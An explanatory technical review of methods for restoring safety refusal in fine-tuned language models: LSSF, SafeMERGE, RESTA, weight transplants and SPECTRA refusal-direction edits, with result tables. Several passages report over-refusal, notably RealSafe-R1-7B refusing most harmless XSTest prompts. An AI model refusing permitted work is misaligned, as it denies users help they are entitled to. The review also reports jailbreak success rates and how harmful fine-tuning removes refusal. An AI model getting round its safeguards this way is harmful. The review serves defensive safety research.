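A vector made from harmful examples can still contain more than safety. Training on them may also shift a model's style or weaken its reasoning, and the difference records those changes too. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, tried to filter them out. They showed the aligned model 128 harmful requests with refusals and recorded the outputs of each layer. A singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which a set of data varies most, then gave a ranked list of output directions for each layer. LSSF keeps the top $r$ of them, as the columns of a matrix $U_r$, and adds only the part of the safety vector that lies along them:

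$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + \alpha\, U_r U_r^{\top} s.$$

Suppose a layer has two outputs, and only the first varies across harmful requests. If the safety vector changes the weight behind the first output by 3 and the weight behind the second by 1, LSSF keeps the first change and discards the second. The number $r$ differs between layers because it depends on how evenly the variation is spread across directions, which Zhou and colleagues measure with an entropy.

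They compared the method with RESTA on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained both models with LoRA to classify news articles and questions from Yahoo Answers, and with full fine-tuning to answer Chinese medical questions. For the medical task, skill is the BLEU score, which measures overlap with the reference answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The safety columns give the share of safe responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

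| Task and model | Skill: fine-tuned | RESTA | LSSF | Safe responses: fine-tuned | RESTA | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, Qwen | 91% | 92% | 92% | 9% | 99% | 100% |
| News, Llama | 86% | 69% | 85% | 4% | 51% | 100% |
| Yahoo, Qwen | 68% | 63% | 68% | 20% | 94% | 100% |
| Yahoo, Llama | 63% | 25% | 64% | 4% | 33% | 100% |
| Medical, Qwen | 44 | 34 | 42 | 21% | 99% | 99% |
| Medical, Llama | 44 | 18 | 42 | 11% | 91% | 99% |

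RESTA's results are far worse here than in its own paper, partly because Zhou and colleagues ran it with $\gamma = 1$, twice the original setting. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well RESTA can perform, but it does show the damage that too strong an addition can do. On the Yahoo questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 63% to 25%, yet the model still responded safely to only a third of the harmful requests. If excessive refusal were the only problem, the model would have declined most of those requests, so the vector must have damaged the model more generally.

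The fine-tuning was also unusual because Zhou and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the task data, and took them from the same public collection as the examples used to build the safety vector. This makes the safety vector close to a direct reversal of the damage, so the near-perfect scores may not carry over to a company's model trained only on harmless medical questions. They didn't measure over-refusal either.

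Their best evidence that the filter works comes from a different experiment, in which they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to withstand jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past refusal. Safe responses to AdvBench rose from 87% to 98%, but the model's score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, fell from 68.3 to 20.0. They then filtered the same weight change and added only its low-rank part to the original model. Safe responses again reached 98% and the reasoning score was 68.5, so at least in this case, the filter kept the safety gain without the loss in reasoning.

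The explanation for this success is weaker. Zhou and colleagues argue that the discarded part can't matter for safety because it doesn't appear among the main directions of the layer's outputs. But on harmful requests, those outputs also reflect grammar, topic and everything else involved in reading a sentence, so their main directions needn't be about safety. Zhou and colleagues compared the filter with DARE, which drops individual numbers at random, but not with the same number of random directions, which would be a useful control.

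### Merging only some layers

SafeMERGE, the method of Djuhera and colleagues, leaves much of the fine-tuned model alone. It works on LoRA updates, one for each weight matrix that LoRA modifies. For each matrix it takes the difference $V$ between the chat model and the base model and asks how well the fine-tuning update $\Delta_f$ fits that difference:

$$\rho = \cos\big(\Delta_f,\; C \Delta_f\big), \qquad C = \frac{V V^{\top}}{\lVert V \rVert}.$$

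The cosine here treats each matrix as one long list of numbers. If $\rho$ falls below a threshold of about 0.7, SafeMERGE replaces the update with a mixture of $\Delta_f$ and the corresponding update from a separate safe model, with 60–90% of the weight on $\Delta_f$. In Llama-2, it replaced 28 of the 64 updates.

SafeMERGE's threshold can catch updates at right angles to the safety direction but not updates opposed to it, although Djuhera and colleagues say it catches both. The inner product of $\Delta_f$ and $C\Delta_f$ equals $\lVert V^{\top} \Delta_f \rVert^2 / \lVert V \rVert$, which is never negative, and reversing the sign of $\Delta_f$ leaves $\rho$ unchanged. An update that exactly undid safety training would therefore score the same as one that exactly repeated it. SafeMERGE would overlook the damage that RESTA assumes, which is a step backwards along the safety vector. Selecting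 matrices by $\rho$ may still be useful for another reason. When Djuhera and colleagues selected them by the distance between weights instead, Llama-3.1's accuracy on school maths fell from 78.5% to 42.1%, and its harmful responses rose from 8.8% to 17.4%.

They compared SafeMERGE with RESTA and with a variant, RESTA-Instruct, that merges the fine-tuned model with the original chat model. The table shows accuracy on PubMedQA, the set of biomedical research questions they fine-tuned the models on, and the share of harmful responses to DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests.

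| Model | Measure | Original | Fine-tuned | RESTA | RESTA-Instruct | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Accuracy | 55.2% | 72.6% | 57.1% | 64.5% | 72.2% |
| | Harmful | 5.0% | 12.5% | 5.8% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy | 74.4% | 78.8% | 75.7% | 77.4% | 79.0% |
| | Harmful | 11.3% | 23.5% | 10.3% | 14.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen-2-7B | Accuracy | 73.6% | 79.6% | 75.8% | 78.5% | 80.3% |
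| | Harmful | 18.2% | 26.0% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 8.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Accuracy | 73.2% | 78.8% | 74.2% | 77.6% | 79.5% |
| | Harmful | 14.2% | 20.2% | 15.7% | 14.9% | 11.1% |

RESTA restored most of the original safety but erased most of what the models had learned from fine-tuning. Llama-2 kept 1.9 of the 17.4 points it had gained. This time the strength was $\gamma = 0.5$, so overshooting is a less likely explanation. The rebuilt vector came from different harmful data. Djuhera and colleagues also found that DARE made the models safer but less accurate, and they tried dropping more of the changes than Bhardwaj and colleagues had. Either difference could explain part of the loss. Together, the two papers suggest that how much of the fine-tuning gain RESTA removes depends heavily on the vector and settings.

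The results for RESTA-Instruct have a simple interpretation. If the merge is an equal average of the fine-tuned model and the chat model, the result is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_{\text{tuned}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_{\text{aligned}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(t - \lambda s).$$

Averaging should halve both the damage and the learning. Llama-2 fits this well, with an accuracy of 64.5%, almost midway between 55.2% and 72.6%, but the other models kept more than half of their gains. Averaging is the only repair in the table that a company could carry out with published weights alone, and it does not single out safety.

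SafeMERGE did best overall, partly because it selects which layers to merge and partly because it merges them with a safer model. That model is the chat model after further training on up to 2,500 public safety examples, which lowered Qwen-2's harmful responses from 18.2% to about 7%. RESTA tries to restore the original model's safety, while SafeMERGE also adds safety that the original never had, which is how Qwen-2 could finish at 8.5%. A fair test of selective merging would give every method the same source of safety. Djuhera and colleagues come closest when they raise the threshold until SafeMERGE merges every layer. Safety then improves a little further and task skill falls, so leaving some layers unmerged seems to protect what the model has learned.

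Djuhera and colleagues warn that an instruct model, meaning a published chat model, may not be safe. They cite Mistral-7B-Instruct as an unsafe example, and Fang and colleagues likewise found that 37% of a Mistral chat model's responses were unsafe before any fine-tuning. In the comparison above, the original Llama-3.1 gave harmful responses more than twice as often as the original Llama-2. A weight difference can restore only as much safety as the aligned model has, so the medical company should test Meta's chat model on dangerous medical requests before copying anything from it.

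### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

LSSF and SafeMERGE both rely on the idea that safety occupies a *subspace*, meaning a limited set of the billions of directions in which a model's weights can change, and that this set can be separated from the directions used for ordinary skills. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* and found no such separation.

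They took the difference in weights between each aligned model and its base model and ranked its directions from strongest to weakest. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either maths problems or harmful answers. They kept only the part of each fine-tuning change that lay along the strongest alignment directions, and compared this with keeping the part along the same number of random directions. If the strongest directions were specific to safety, they should matter a lot for harmful training and very little for maths. The table shows the results of keeping a quarter of the directions, with harmfulness scored by a judge from 1 to 5.

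| Model | Measure | Before fine-tuning | Whole change | Strongest quarter | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Maths accuracy | 47% | 61% | 53% | 50% |
| | Harmfulness | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Llama-2 7B | Maths accuracy | 20% | 30% | 24% | 23% |
| | Harmfulness | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

Ponkshe and colleagues infer that the strongest directions are simply the ones in which any change has a large effect. The Qwen results fit this conclusion, since the strongest directions carried a little under half of the effect on both harmfulness and maths, and random directions carried about a fifth of each. The Llama-2 results fit less well. The strongest directions carried about 36% of the added harmfulness, compared with 10% for random ones, whereas for maths the shares were about 40% and 30%. The alignment difference in Llama-2 seems to contain something that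 matters more for safety than for maths, although the accuracy figures are too coarse to show how much more.

Ponkshe and colleagues also fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the weight change that lay along the alignment directions. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, and maths accuracy fell faster. They also measured how far the main directions of different weight changes overlap. Harmful training and alignment never had the largest overlap, in any layer of any model, although a shared safety subspace should make them overlap the most because they push refusal in opposite ways. In the paper's main comparison, harmful training overlapped most with maths training. They also compared the models' internal activations on maths problems and on two sets of harmful prompts. The activations on the two harmful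 sets sometimes had less in common with each other than with those on the maths problems.

These results count against methods that protect safety by blocking or removing a few directions, since those directions also carry useful learning. They also explain why adding a safety vector tends to reduce some task skill. They don't refute RESTA, because Ponkshe and colleagues never added a safety vector to a damaged model. RESTA can work with directions that also affect other skills, as long as adding the vector helps refusal more than it harms everything else, as it did in the Llama-2 experiments.

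The overlap measure also ignores the direction of a change. A safety vector and its opposite lie in the same subspace, so they overlap completely. Two changes can also lie in the same plane at right angles to each other. The large overlap between maths training and harmful training therefore shows that both change the same part of the model, but not that they change it in the same way.

The conflict with LSSF is more direct, since Zhou and colleagues describe their subspace as isolated from general abilities. But Ponkshe and colleagues mostly derived their directions from weight differences, while LSSF derives its own from a layer's outputs on harmful requests. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, found that this choice matters. They froze the weights most important for safety before fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, then measured unsafe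 behaviour on plain requests and three kinds of attack. With nothing frozen, the average score was 53.8, where lower is safer. Freezing 10% of the ordinary weights lowered it to 34.0, and freezing 50% lowered it to 18.4. When they first rewrote the weights in terms of directions taken from activations on safety examples, freezing only 10% lowered the score to 14.7.

Safety can therefore be scattered across individual weights and still be fairly concentrated along well-chosen directions. Kim and colleagues' method prevents damage but can't repair it, and it needs safety examples to find the directions. Their result doesn't affect RESTA's basic step, because adding a vector gives the same model whichever directions are used to describe the weights. It's more relevant to DARE, which drops individual weights. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025)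 proves a related result, that a safety subspace is easier to recover from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many rarely active parts, than from the raw activations. The proof assumes that activations are sparse combinations of such features.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested whether different safety data identify the same "safety region" in a model. They used ten sets of harmful requests to locate the region with several published methods, then divided the number of weights or neurons common to all ten regions by the number that appeared in at least one. Most results lay between 0.28 and 0.72, and they fell sharply after the researchers removed parts that also mattered for ordinary requests. In Llama-2, for example, one method's score dropped from 0.62 to 0.16.

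Li, Su and colleagues conclude that current methods don't find a stable region. Their measure is strict, however. Suppose 80% of each region is common to all ten, and the remaining 20% is different every time. The score is then

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 10 \times 0.2} \approx 0.29,$$

about the lowest of the typical results. A low score is compatible with a large stable core. The drop after removing the shared parts is harder to explain away, and it agrees with Ponkshe and colleagues that much of what supports refusal also supports ordinary skills.

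The dispute matters less to the medical company than its own measurements. Adding a vector is quick, so the company can try several strengths and check refusal, over-refusal and medical accuracy at each. If every strength that restores refusal also lowers accuracy too much, it will need a smaller edit. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that, within a single model, one direction in the activations can strongly control refusal even if safety has no subspace of its own. Chhabra and colleagues inject such a direction into a low-rank part of the fine-tuned model's weights.

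## Changing only the weights that carry refusal

Adding a safety vector changes nearly every weight in a model, including weights that hold what the model learned in fine-tuning. If refusal depends mainly on one part of the network, a company could repair that part and leave the rest unchanged.

Each layer of a language model has two components. *Attention* brings in information from earlier tokens, and the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token position separately. Both add their output to the *residual stream*, a running list of numbers for that position:

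$$x' = x + a(x), \qquad x'' = x' + m(x').$$

Here $a$ is the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. Later layers work on the sum of everything that earlier layers have added.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He et al., 2026) measured what the attention and MLP layers each contribute in 18 pairs of base and chat models. A simple classifier distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately using attention outputs than using MLP outputs, but the MLP outputs did more to make refusal words likely on harmful requests. Post-training strengthened this MLP effect in all 18 pairs but didn't systematically make harmful requests easier to detect. This suggests that base models already distinguish harmful requests and that safety training mainly connects that distinction to refusal.

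### Transplanting weights

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, replaced selected weight matrices in an unaligned model with the matching matrices from an aligned one and left all other weights unchanged. For the replaced matrices, this is the same as adding the whole weight difference at strength 1.

They used two pairs of models. The first was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 28 layers, and RealSafe-R1-7B, the same model after safety training. The second was Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and saferlhf_ultra_sft, a public safety fine-tune of its chat version. The models in the second pair also differ in Meta's general post-training, so a transplant between them transfers more than safety.

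The test used 30 requests from each of three sets. The aligned model had refused all of these requests, and the unaligned model had answered them. A count of 19 out of 30 therefore means that the transplant restored about 63% of the missing refusals. The hybrid model wouldn't necessarily refuse 63% of harmful requests in general.

| Aligned model | Weights replaced | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
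|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe-R1-7B | All attention | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| | All MLP | 19 | 17 | 27 |
| | First half of the layers | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| | Second half of the layers | 9 | 11 | 18 |
| saferlhf_ultra_sft | All attention | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| | All MLP | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| | First half of the layers | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| | Second half of the layers | 0 | 2 | 0 |

MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention weights in every comparison. When Zong and colleagues repeated the test on the first pair with 100 new requests, the difference was even larger, with 61 refusals for MLP weights and 8 for attention weights.

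But the MLP matrices in the Qwen model also hold about seven times as many weights as the attention matrices, so the MLP weights of four layers are about as numerous as the attention weights of all 28. When Zong and colleagues transplanted MLP weights four layers at a time, each block restored between 4 and 13 of the 100 refusals. The attention weights restored 8, about as many as an average MLP block of the same size. The experiment shows that a company would have to move MLP weights to restore most of the refusals, but not that an MLP weight matters more than an attention weight. The measurements by Weng and colleagues are better evidence of a special role for the MLP, because they compare the outputs of the two components directly.

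### Over-refusal comes with the weights

The full MLP transplant from RealSafe-R1-7B also made the hybrid refuse 11 of 30 harmless TwinPrompt requests, while the attention transplant added no refusals. In the larger test, the figures were 33 of 100 for the MLP transplant and 2 of 100 for the attention transplant.

These harmless requests had been filtered in a similar way, keeping only those that the aligned model refused and the unaligned one didn't. So the transplant carried over about a third of the aligned model's extra over-refusal, along with 61% of its extra refusal of harmful requests. The transplant was somewhat selective, but the aligned model had a great deal of over-refusal to carry over. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, had trained that model on 15,000 refusals of harmful requests, with no harmless requests to balance them. On XSTest, which includes harmless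 prompts that merely sound dangerous, RealSafe-R1-7B fully refused 88.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with 8.4% for the DeepSeek model it came from. The paper calls the increase in refusals of safe prompts slight, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

Larger RealSafe models over-refused much less, and the 32-billion-parameter version refused 18.8% of the same prompts. A company should therefore measure over-refusal in the particular aligned model before taking weights from it. The Llama pair showed less over-refusal after a full MLP transplant, refusing none of the 5 harmless TwinPrompt requests that had passed the filter and 3 of the 18 from SGXSTest. These samples are too small to establish that this transplant was more selective.

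### The middle layers and the falling counts

Zong and colleagues used a greedy search to find which MLP layers matter most. They started with the unaligned model, added whichever four-layer block restored the most refusals, and repeated this until they had transplanted every block. They ran six searches, one for each combination of model pair and test set, and layers 8 to 11 came first in all of them. In the larger test, this block again restored the most refusals on its own (13 of 100), and the hybrid refused only one of the 100 harmless requests.

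The six-out-of-six result is weaker than it seems. For the Llama pair on SGXSTest, no single block restored any refusals, so a tie-break that counted other safe answers decided the choice. For the RealSafe pair on the same set, five of the seven blocks tied at three refusals.

Weng and colleagues found the strongest MLP contributions to refusal much later in the network. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the positive contribution before post-training and 64% afterwards. Both findings could be true if the middle layers start a signal that later layers turn into words. A late block transplanted on its own would then receive little signal to convert. Neither paper tests this explanation.

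Adding another aligned block sometimes reduced refusal. On TwinPrompt, the RealSafe hybrid refused 24 harmful requests with six blocks and 19 with all seven, while its over-refusals rose from 9 to 11. Zong and colleagues attribute such drops to interactions between blocks. Safety training adjusted the aligned blocks together, so each one works best on the outputs of its aligned neighbours, but in a hybrid some of its inputs come from unaligned layers. Single layers also combined unpredictably. On SGXSTest, layer 8 alone restored five refusals and layer 10 alone restored one, but together they restored none.

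Chance probably explains some of these drops. Zong and colleagues sampled answers at random, so the same model can give different results. Every search ends with the same full MLP transplant, yet in three over-refusal tests on another set, OR-Bench, the transplant for the RealSafe pair refused 3, 3 and 6 of 30 harmless prompts. Most of the drops in refusal were no larger than that difference. The search also makes a drop at the end more likely, because each earlier step keeps the best of several noisy results and the last step has only one block left to try. The fall from 24 to 19 is harder to explain by chance, but in the larger test the last block lowered the count only from 64 to 61.

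A full MLP transplant needs no data, but choosing which blocks to transplant requires harmful requests. The medical company could put Meta's original MLP matrices back into its model, but this would delete whatever medical training had changed in them. Zong and colleagues didn't measure how much task skill is lost. *NLSR* (2024) describes an earlier method that replaces fewer weights. The method strengthens the aligned model's safety, identifies the neurons most important to safety, and copies them into the fine-tuned model in the layers where the corresponding neurons have changed most.

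### Estimating the refusal direction

SPECTRA, a method from Chhabra and colleagues, keeps the fine-tuned weights and adds a small correction to one or two matrices in a single layer. The correction strengthens the original aligned model's refusal direction.

To estimate that direction, they took 160 harmful requests from four public safety datasets and 160 harmless ones from Alpaca, and set aside 32 of each for validation. They ran the original model on the other 128 of each and recorded its activations. As König and colleagues did, they subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one, here for each layer $l$ and token position $i$:

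$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128} \sum_{\text{harmful } p} x_i^{(l)}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{128} \sum_{\text{harmless } p} x_i^{(l)}(p).$$

If the average activation is $(3, 1)$ on harmful requests and $(1, 1)$ on harmless ones, the difference is $(2, 0)$, so only the first number distinguishes the two groups.

A difference of averages also picks up anything else that separates the two sets, such as topic or phrasing. Chhabra and colleagues therefore tested each candidate direction on the validation requests and chose the one on which refusal depended most. Adding it also had to make the model refuse harmless requests, which shows that it affects refusal itself. They also excluded directions that strongly affected ordinary answers and directions from the last fifth of the layers.

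### An update that depends on the input

The next step finds the part of a weight matrix $W$ that is most active on harmful requests. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this and a dataset of 420 harmful requests with Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals. Chhabra and colleagues ran the fine-tuned model on this data and collected the inputs to $W$ as the columns of a matrix $X$. As in LSSF, a singular value decomposition of the outputs $WX$ gives the $\rho$ most active output directions as the columns of a matrix $U$, and the projection $\Pi = UU^{\top}$ keeps only the part of an output that lies along them.

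SPECTRA then changes the matrix to

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top} \Pi W,$$

where $r$ is the original model's refusal direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. To find out what this does, take any input $x$ and write $h = Wx$ for the old output. The new output is

$$h' = Wx + \alpha\, r r^{\top} \Pi W x = h + \underbrace{\alpha\,(r^{\top} \Pi h)}_{\beta}\, r.$$

The quantity in brackets is a single number, so the edit adds $\beta$ times the refusal direction to the output. The weights are fixed, but $\beta$ changes with the input. $\beta$ is large when the active part of the output already points along $r$, and zero when that part is perpendicular to $r$.

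Suppose the layer has three outputs, the projection keeps the first two, $r = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. If a harmful request gives $h = (5, 2, 0)$, then $\beta = 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 5 = 0.3$. If a harmless request gives $h = (0, 2, 5)$, the projection discards the 5 and $\beta = 0$. Without the projection, the harmless request would have $\beta = 0.4$, and the edit would push it towards refusal more strongly than the harmful one.

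The algebra doesn't guarantee that real requests behave like this. The edit can only amplify a signal that the layer already produces. If the layer adds nothing along $r$ on a harmful request, $\beta$ is also zero, and if the signal is negative, the edit moves the output further from refusal. The projection is also less restrictive than "low-rank" suggests, since it kept between half and three quarters of the output directions on the Llama 2 models.

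An earlier method, ROSI, shows what the dependence on $r$ adds. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, estimated a safety direction $s$ from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, and changed every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W + \alpha\, s\, \bar{w}^{\top}.$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the average of the rows of $W$, so $\bar{w}^{\top} x$ is the average of the layer's outputs. The strength of the steering still varies with the input, but this average has no particular connection to harm. ROSI raised refusal in all nine aligned chat models tested, by up to 18.2 percentage points. The largest side effect was a 7.2-point drop in compliance with harmless instructions, in a model with half a billion parameters.

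### Results on fine-tuned models

Chhabra and colleagues tested SPECTRA on five public fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-IT, Google's chat model. The table gives attack success rates before and after the edit. In the altered-sampling test, the attacker changes how the model samples tokens. GPTFuzz and TAP are automated searches for wordings that get past refusal. The in-domain requests are harmful questions from the model's own field.

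| Model | GCG | Altered sampling | GPTFuzz | TAP | In-domain requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 31% → 6% | 18.4% → 9.6% | 8.8% → 0% | 22% → 0% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
| Llama 2, law | 66% → 43% | 29.6% → 23.2% | 15% → 13% | 58% → 0% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama 2, finance | 62% → 47% | 29.0% → 29.0% | 7.8% → 7.8% | 28% → 0% | 8.5% → 7.1% |
| Gemma 2, medical | 36% → 0% | 9.4% → 5.6% | 68.6% → 7.0% | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
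| Gemma 2, finance | 66% → 1% | 49.2% → 16.0% | 64.7% → 0% | 8% → 10% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

The Gemma finance model improved most. It answered 102 of 142 harmful financial questions before the edit and 10 after it. The Llama finance model barely changed on the same questions, going from 12 answers to 10. Two of the attacks worked on it as often as before, and 47% of GCG attacks still succeeded. A company couldn't assume from the Gemma result that the edit would work on its own model.

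For the Gemma models, the reported strength for the MLP matrix was 0.00, so the edit changed only an attention matrix. This is consistent with the transplant results, because anything that attention adds to the residual stream reaches every later MLP. A repair can therefore be made in a different place from the original damage.

The edit only slightly reduced the models' task skill. It did not change either medical model's scores on two sets of medical questions. The largest loss was in the Gemma finance model, whose accuracy on a general test of yes-or-no questions fell from 91% to 86%.

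SPECTRA also raised over-refusal very little. It changed the share of refusals on 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points, while ROSI added an average of 7.5 points and SafeMERGE, the selective merging method, added 15. But this is an easy test for SPECTRA, because Alpaca instructions seldom sound dangerous and the harmless examples used to estimate the direction also came from Alpaca.

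### Why the original direction worked better

A company could instead strengthen the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction. Chhabra and colleagues compared the two directions on the medical Llama, without the projection. Using the original model's direction cut the success rate of GCG attacks from 31% to 4%, while using the fine-tuned model's direction at the same layer cut it only to 25%. The 4% result came from layer 13, where refusal was easiest to influence in the fine-tuned model. At layer 14, the corresponding layer in the original, the same direction left the rate at 20%.

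After fine-tuning, both directions separated harmful from harmless requests less well, and each had lost roughly a quarter of its strength on harmful ones. Fine-tuning did not damage the model's own direction more than the other. Nearly all of the loss in strength came from weaker signals from earlier layers, and very little came from the weights that SPECTRA edits. The edit makes up for the missing signal without reversing the change that caused it.

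The two edits differed in how selective they were at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its answer. At that token, the edit with the original direction was much stronger on harmful requests than on harmless ones, while the edit with the fine-tuned model's direction was only slightly stronger on harmful ones.

This may be due more to the token position than to the original model. The selection procedure took the original model's direction from the last token and the fine-tuned model's direction from four tokens earlier. A direction taken from the fine-tuned model's last token might have worked just as well, but Chhabra and colleagues didn't inject one, and they made the comparison on only one model.

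The same experiment casts some doubt on the projection. Without it, the original direction gave 4% on GCG and 10.8% on altered sampling, compared with 6% and 9.6% for the full method. The projection is meant to protect harmless requests, but Chhabra and colleagues report no over-refusal figures for the version without it.

### A harder test of over-refusal

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested a method similar to SPECTRA on a wider range of public models. They estimated directions once from an aligned model and added the same patch to several of its fine-tunes. The patch is $\lambda\, v v^{\top} W$, where $v$ is the direction and $\lambda$ the strength. In the version below, each layer has its own direction and there is no projection. Their over-refusal tests use harmless prompts that sound dangerous. All figures are changes in percentage points.

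| Fine-tuned models | Safety score | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Eight from Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | +2.1 |
| Four from Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | +1.9 |
| Four from Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +4.4 |
| Four from Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | +7.6 |

Over-refusal rose in every group, and in the two groups of larger models it rose more than safety did. The Llama-3.1-8B models had lost no safety on average, so the patch had little to repair. Three of the eight smallest Llama models got worse overall. All three judge models agreed on only 22% of the responses, so differences of a point or two mean little.

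Part of the rise in over-refusal came from the choice of harmless prompts. Han and Takahashi first estimated the directions with prompts from over-refusal and general knowledge tests, then replaced these with ordinary Alpaca instructions on two of the models. Over-refusal on those models rose by 4.8 and 4.2 points with the first set but fell by 1.2 and 4.5 points with Alpaca. Safety still improved, although on one model the gain shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6. This gives some support to SPECTRA's use of Alpaca prompts, but SPECTRA still needs a test on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

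### What the medical company would need

SPECTRA needs general safety prompts for the direction and the projection, and it also needs its strength and rank tuned for each model. The reported strengths range from 0.01 to 0.1. Chhabra and colleagues show how GCG success varies with the strength. GCG is also one of their tests, so if they used GCG success to choose the settings, the GCG results are somewhat optimistic.

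None of the SPECTRA experiments used Llama 3.1, the company's starting model, and results from another study of that model give a reason for caution. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful examples until it stopped refusing. Writing the original refusal direction back into its activations recovered little refusal, but replacing all of the activations at a suitable layer restored it, so the damage wasn't confined to one direction. They also found that protecting a place where refusal can be restored doesn't necessarily preserve refusal.

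Harmless medical training may do less damage than training on harmful examples, or a different kind of damage. The company can test this with little compute, since the edit needs no training and Han and Takahashi estimated directions for their smallest models in one or two minutes on a single GPU.

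## Models that do not share starting weights

Safety vectors, MLP transplants and edits like SPECTRA all assume that the aligned model and the derived model come from the same checkpoint. If the medical company rebuilds its assistant on another developer's base model and the new assistant refuses too little, the company can still have Meta's chat model write refusals and train the new assistant on them. Training on the chat model's answers to harmless prompts would probably help less, because subliminal learning is much weaker between unrelated models. Researchers have also tried to transfer behaviour without training, by translating a weight change or an intervention on activations from one model to the other.

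### Why the same position can do different work

Consider a tiny network that gives each request a refusal score. Its inputs are $x_1$, how harmful the request is, and $x_2$, how medical it is. Between input and output are two *hidden units*, which hold intermediate results. Models A and B have the same two units in opposite orders:

$$\text{A: } h = (x_1, x_2),\ \text{score} = 0.5\,h_1 \qquad \text{B: } h = (x_2, x_1),\ \text{score} = 0.5\,h_2.$$

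Both models give every request the same score. Safety training then raises A's output weight on the harm unit from 0.5 to 2, so the safety vector for the output weights is $(1.5, 0)$. Adding it to model B gives

$$(0, 0.5) + (1.5, 0) = (1.5, 0.5).$$

After the addition, a harmful request with inputs $(1, 0)$ still scores only 0.5 in B, while the score of a harmless medical question with inputs $(0, 1)$ rises from 0 to 1.5. The addition has caused over-refusal without raising the harmful request's score. If we swap the vector's two entries before adding it, B's weights become $(0, 2)$ and its scores match those of the safety-trained A.

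The same freedom exists in larger networks. Let $W$ be the weights into a layer of hidden units, $V$ the weights out of it, $\sigma$ the function applied to each unit separately, and $P$ a matrix that reorders the units. Then

$$V P^{\top} \sigma(P W x) = V P^{\top} P\, \sigma(W x) = V \sigma(W x).$$

A layer with $n$ units has $n!$ orderings that compute the same thing, so two models trained from different random weights are unlikely to end up with the same one.

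Transfer can still work between different releases. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) reports that adding the fine-tuning changes from Llama 3.0 8B directly to Llama 3.1 8B raised accuracy by 46.9% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The resulting model outperformed Meta's own Llama 3.1 chat model. In controlled experiments, transfer worked best when the two models were linearly connected, meaning that models on the straight line between their weights also perform well. The tiny models A and B are not linearly connected. Halfway between them, the score is $0.25\,(x_1 + x_2)$, which is the same for a medical question as for a harmful request. If the company's two base models have the same architecture, it can check for a linear connection by averaging their weights and measuring the loss on ordinary text before adding any fine-tuning changes.

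### Reordering the units first

When the architectures match, a program can try to undo the reordering. Git Re-Basin, an earlier method by Ainsworth and colleagues, pairs units whose weights are similar. In the example, the weights into A's units are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and those into B's are $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The inner products of the paired weights add up to 0 in the existing order and 2 if B's units are swapped, so the method swaps them. In a deep network, reordering one layer also reorders the inputs to the next, and finding the best orders for all layers together is computationally intractable. Git Re-Basin therefore adjusts one layer at a time while holding its neighbours fixed, and repeats until the orders stop changing.

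Transformers add two complications. Attention has several parallel *heads*, and matching all of a layer's attention units at once can mix units from different heads, which changes what the layer computes. The residual stream also adds each layer's input to its output, so the sum is wrong if the two are in different orders.

*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani et al., 2025) handles both problems with a method called TransFusion. It first pairs whole heads by comparing the singular values of their weight matrices, which stay the same when rows or columns are reordered. It then matches units within each pair of heads. For the residual stream, it inserts a reordering step so that both parts of the sum are in the same order. The method computes the complete reordering $\pi$ from weights alone and applies it to the *task vector* $\tau$, the weight change from fine-tuning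 the old model. The new model becomes $\theta_B + \alpha\,\pi(\tau)$, where $\alpha$ scales the added change.

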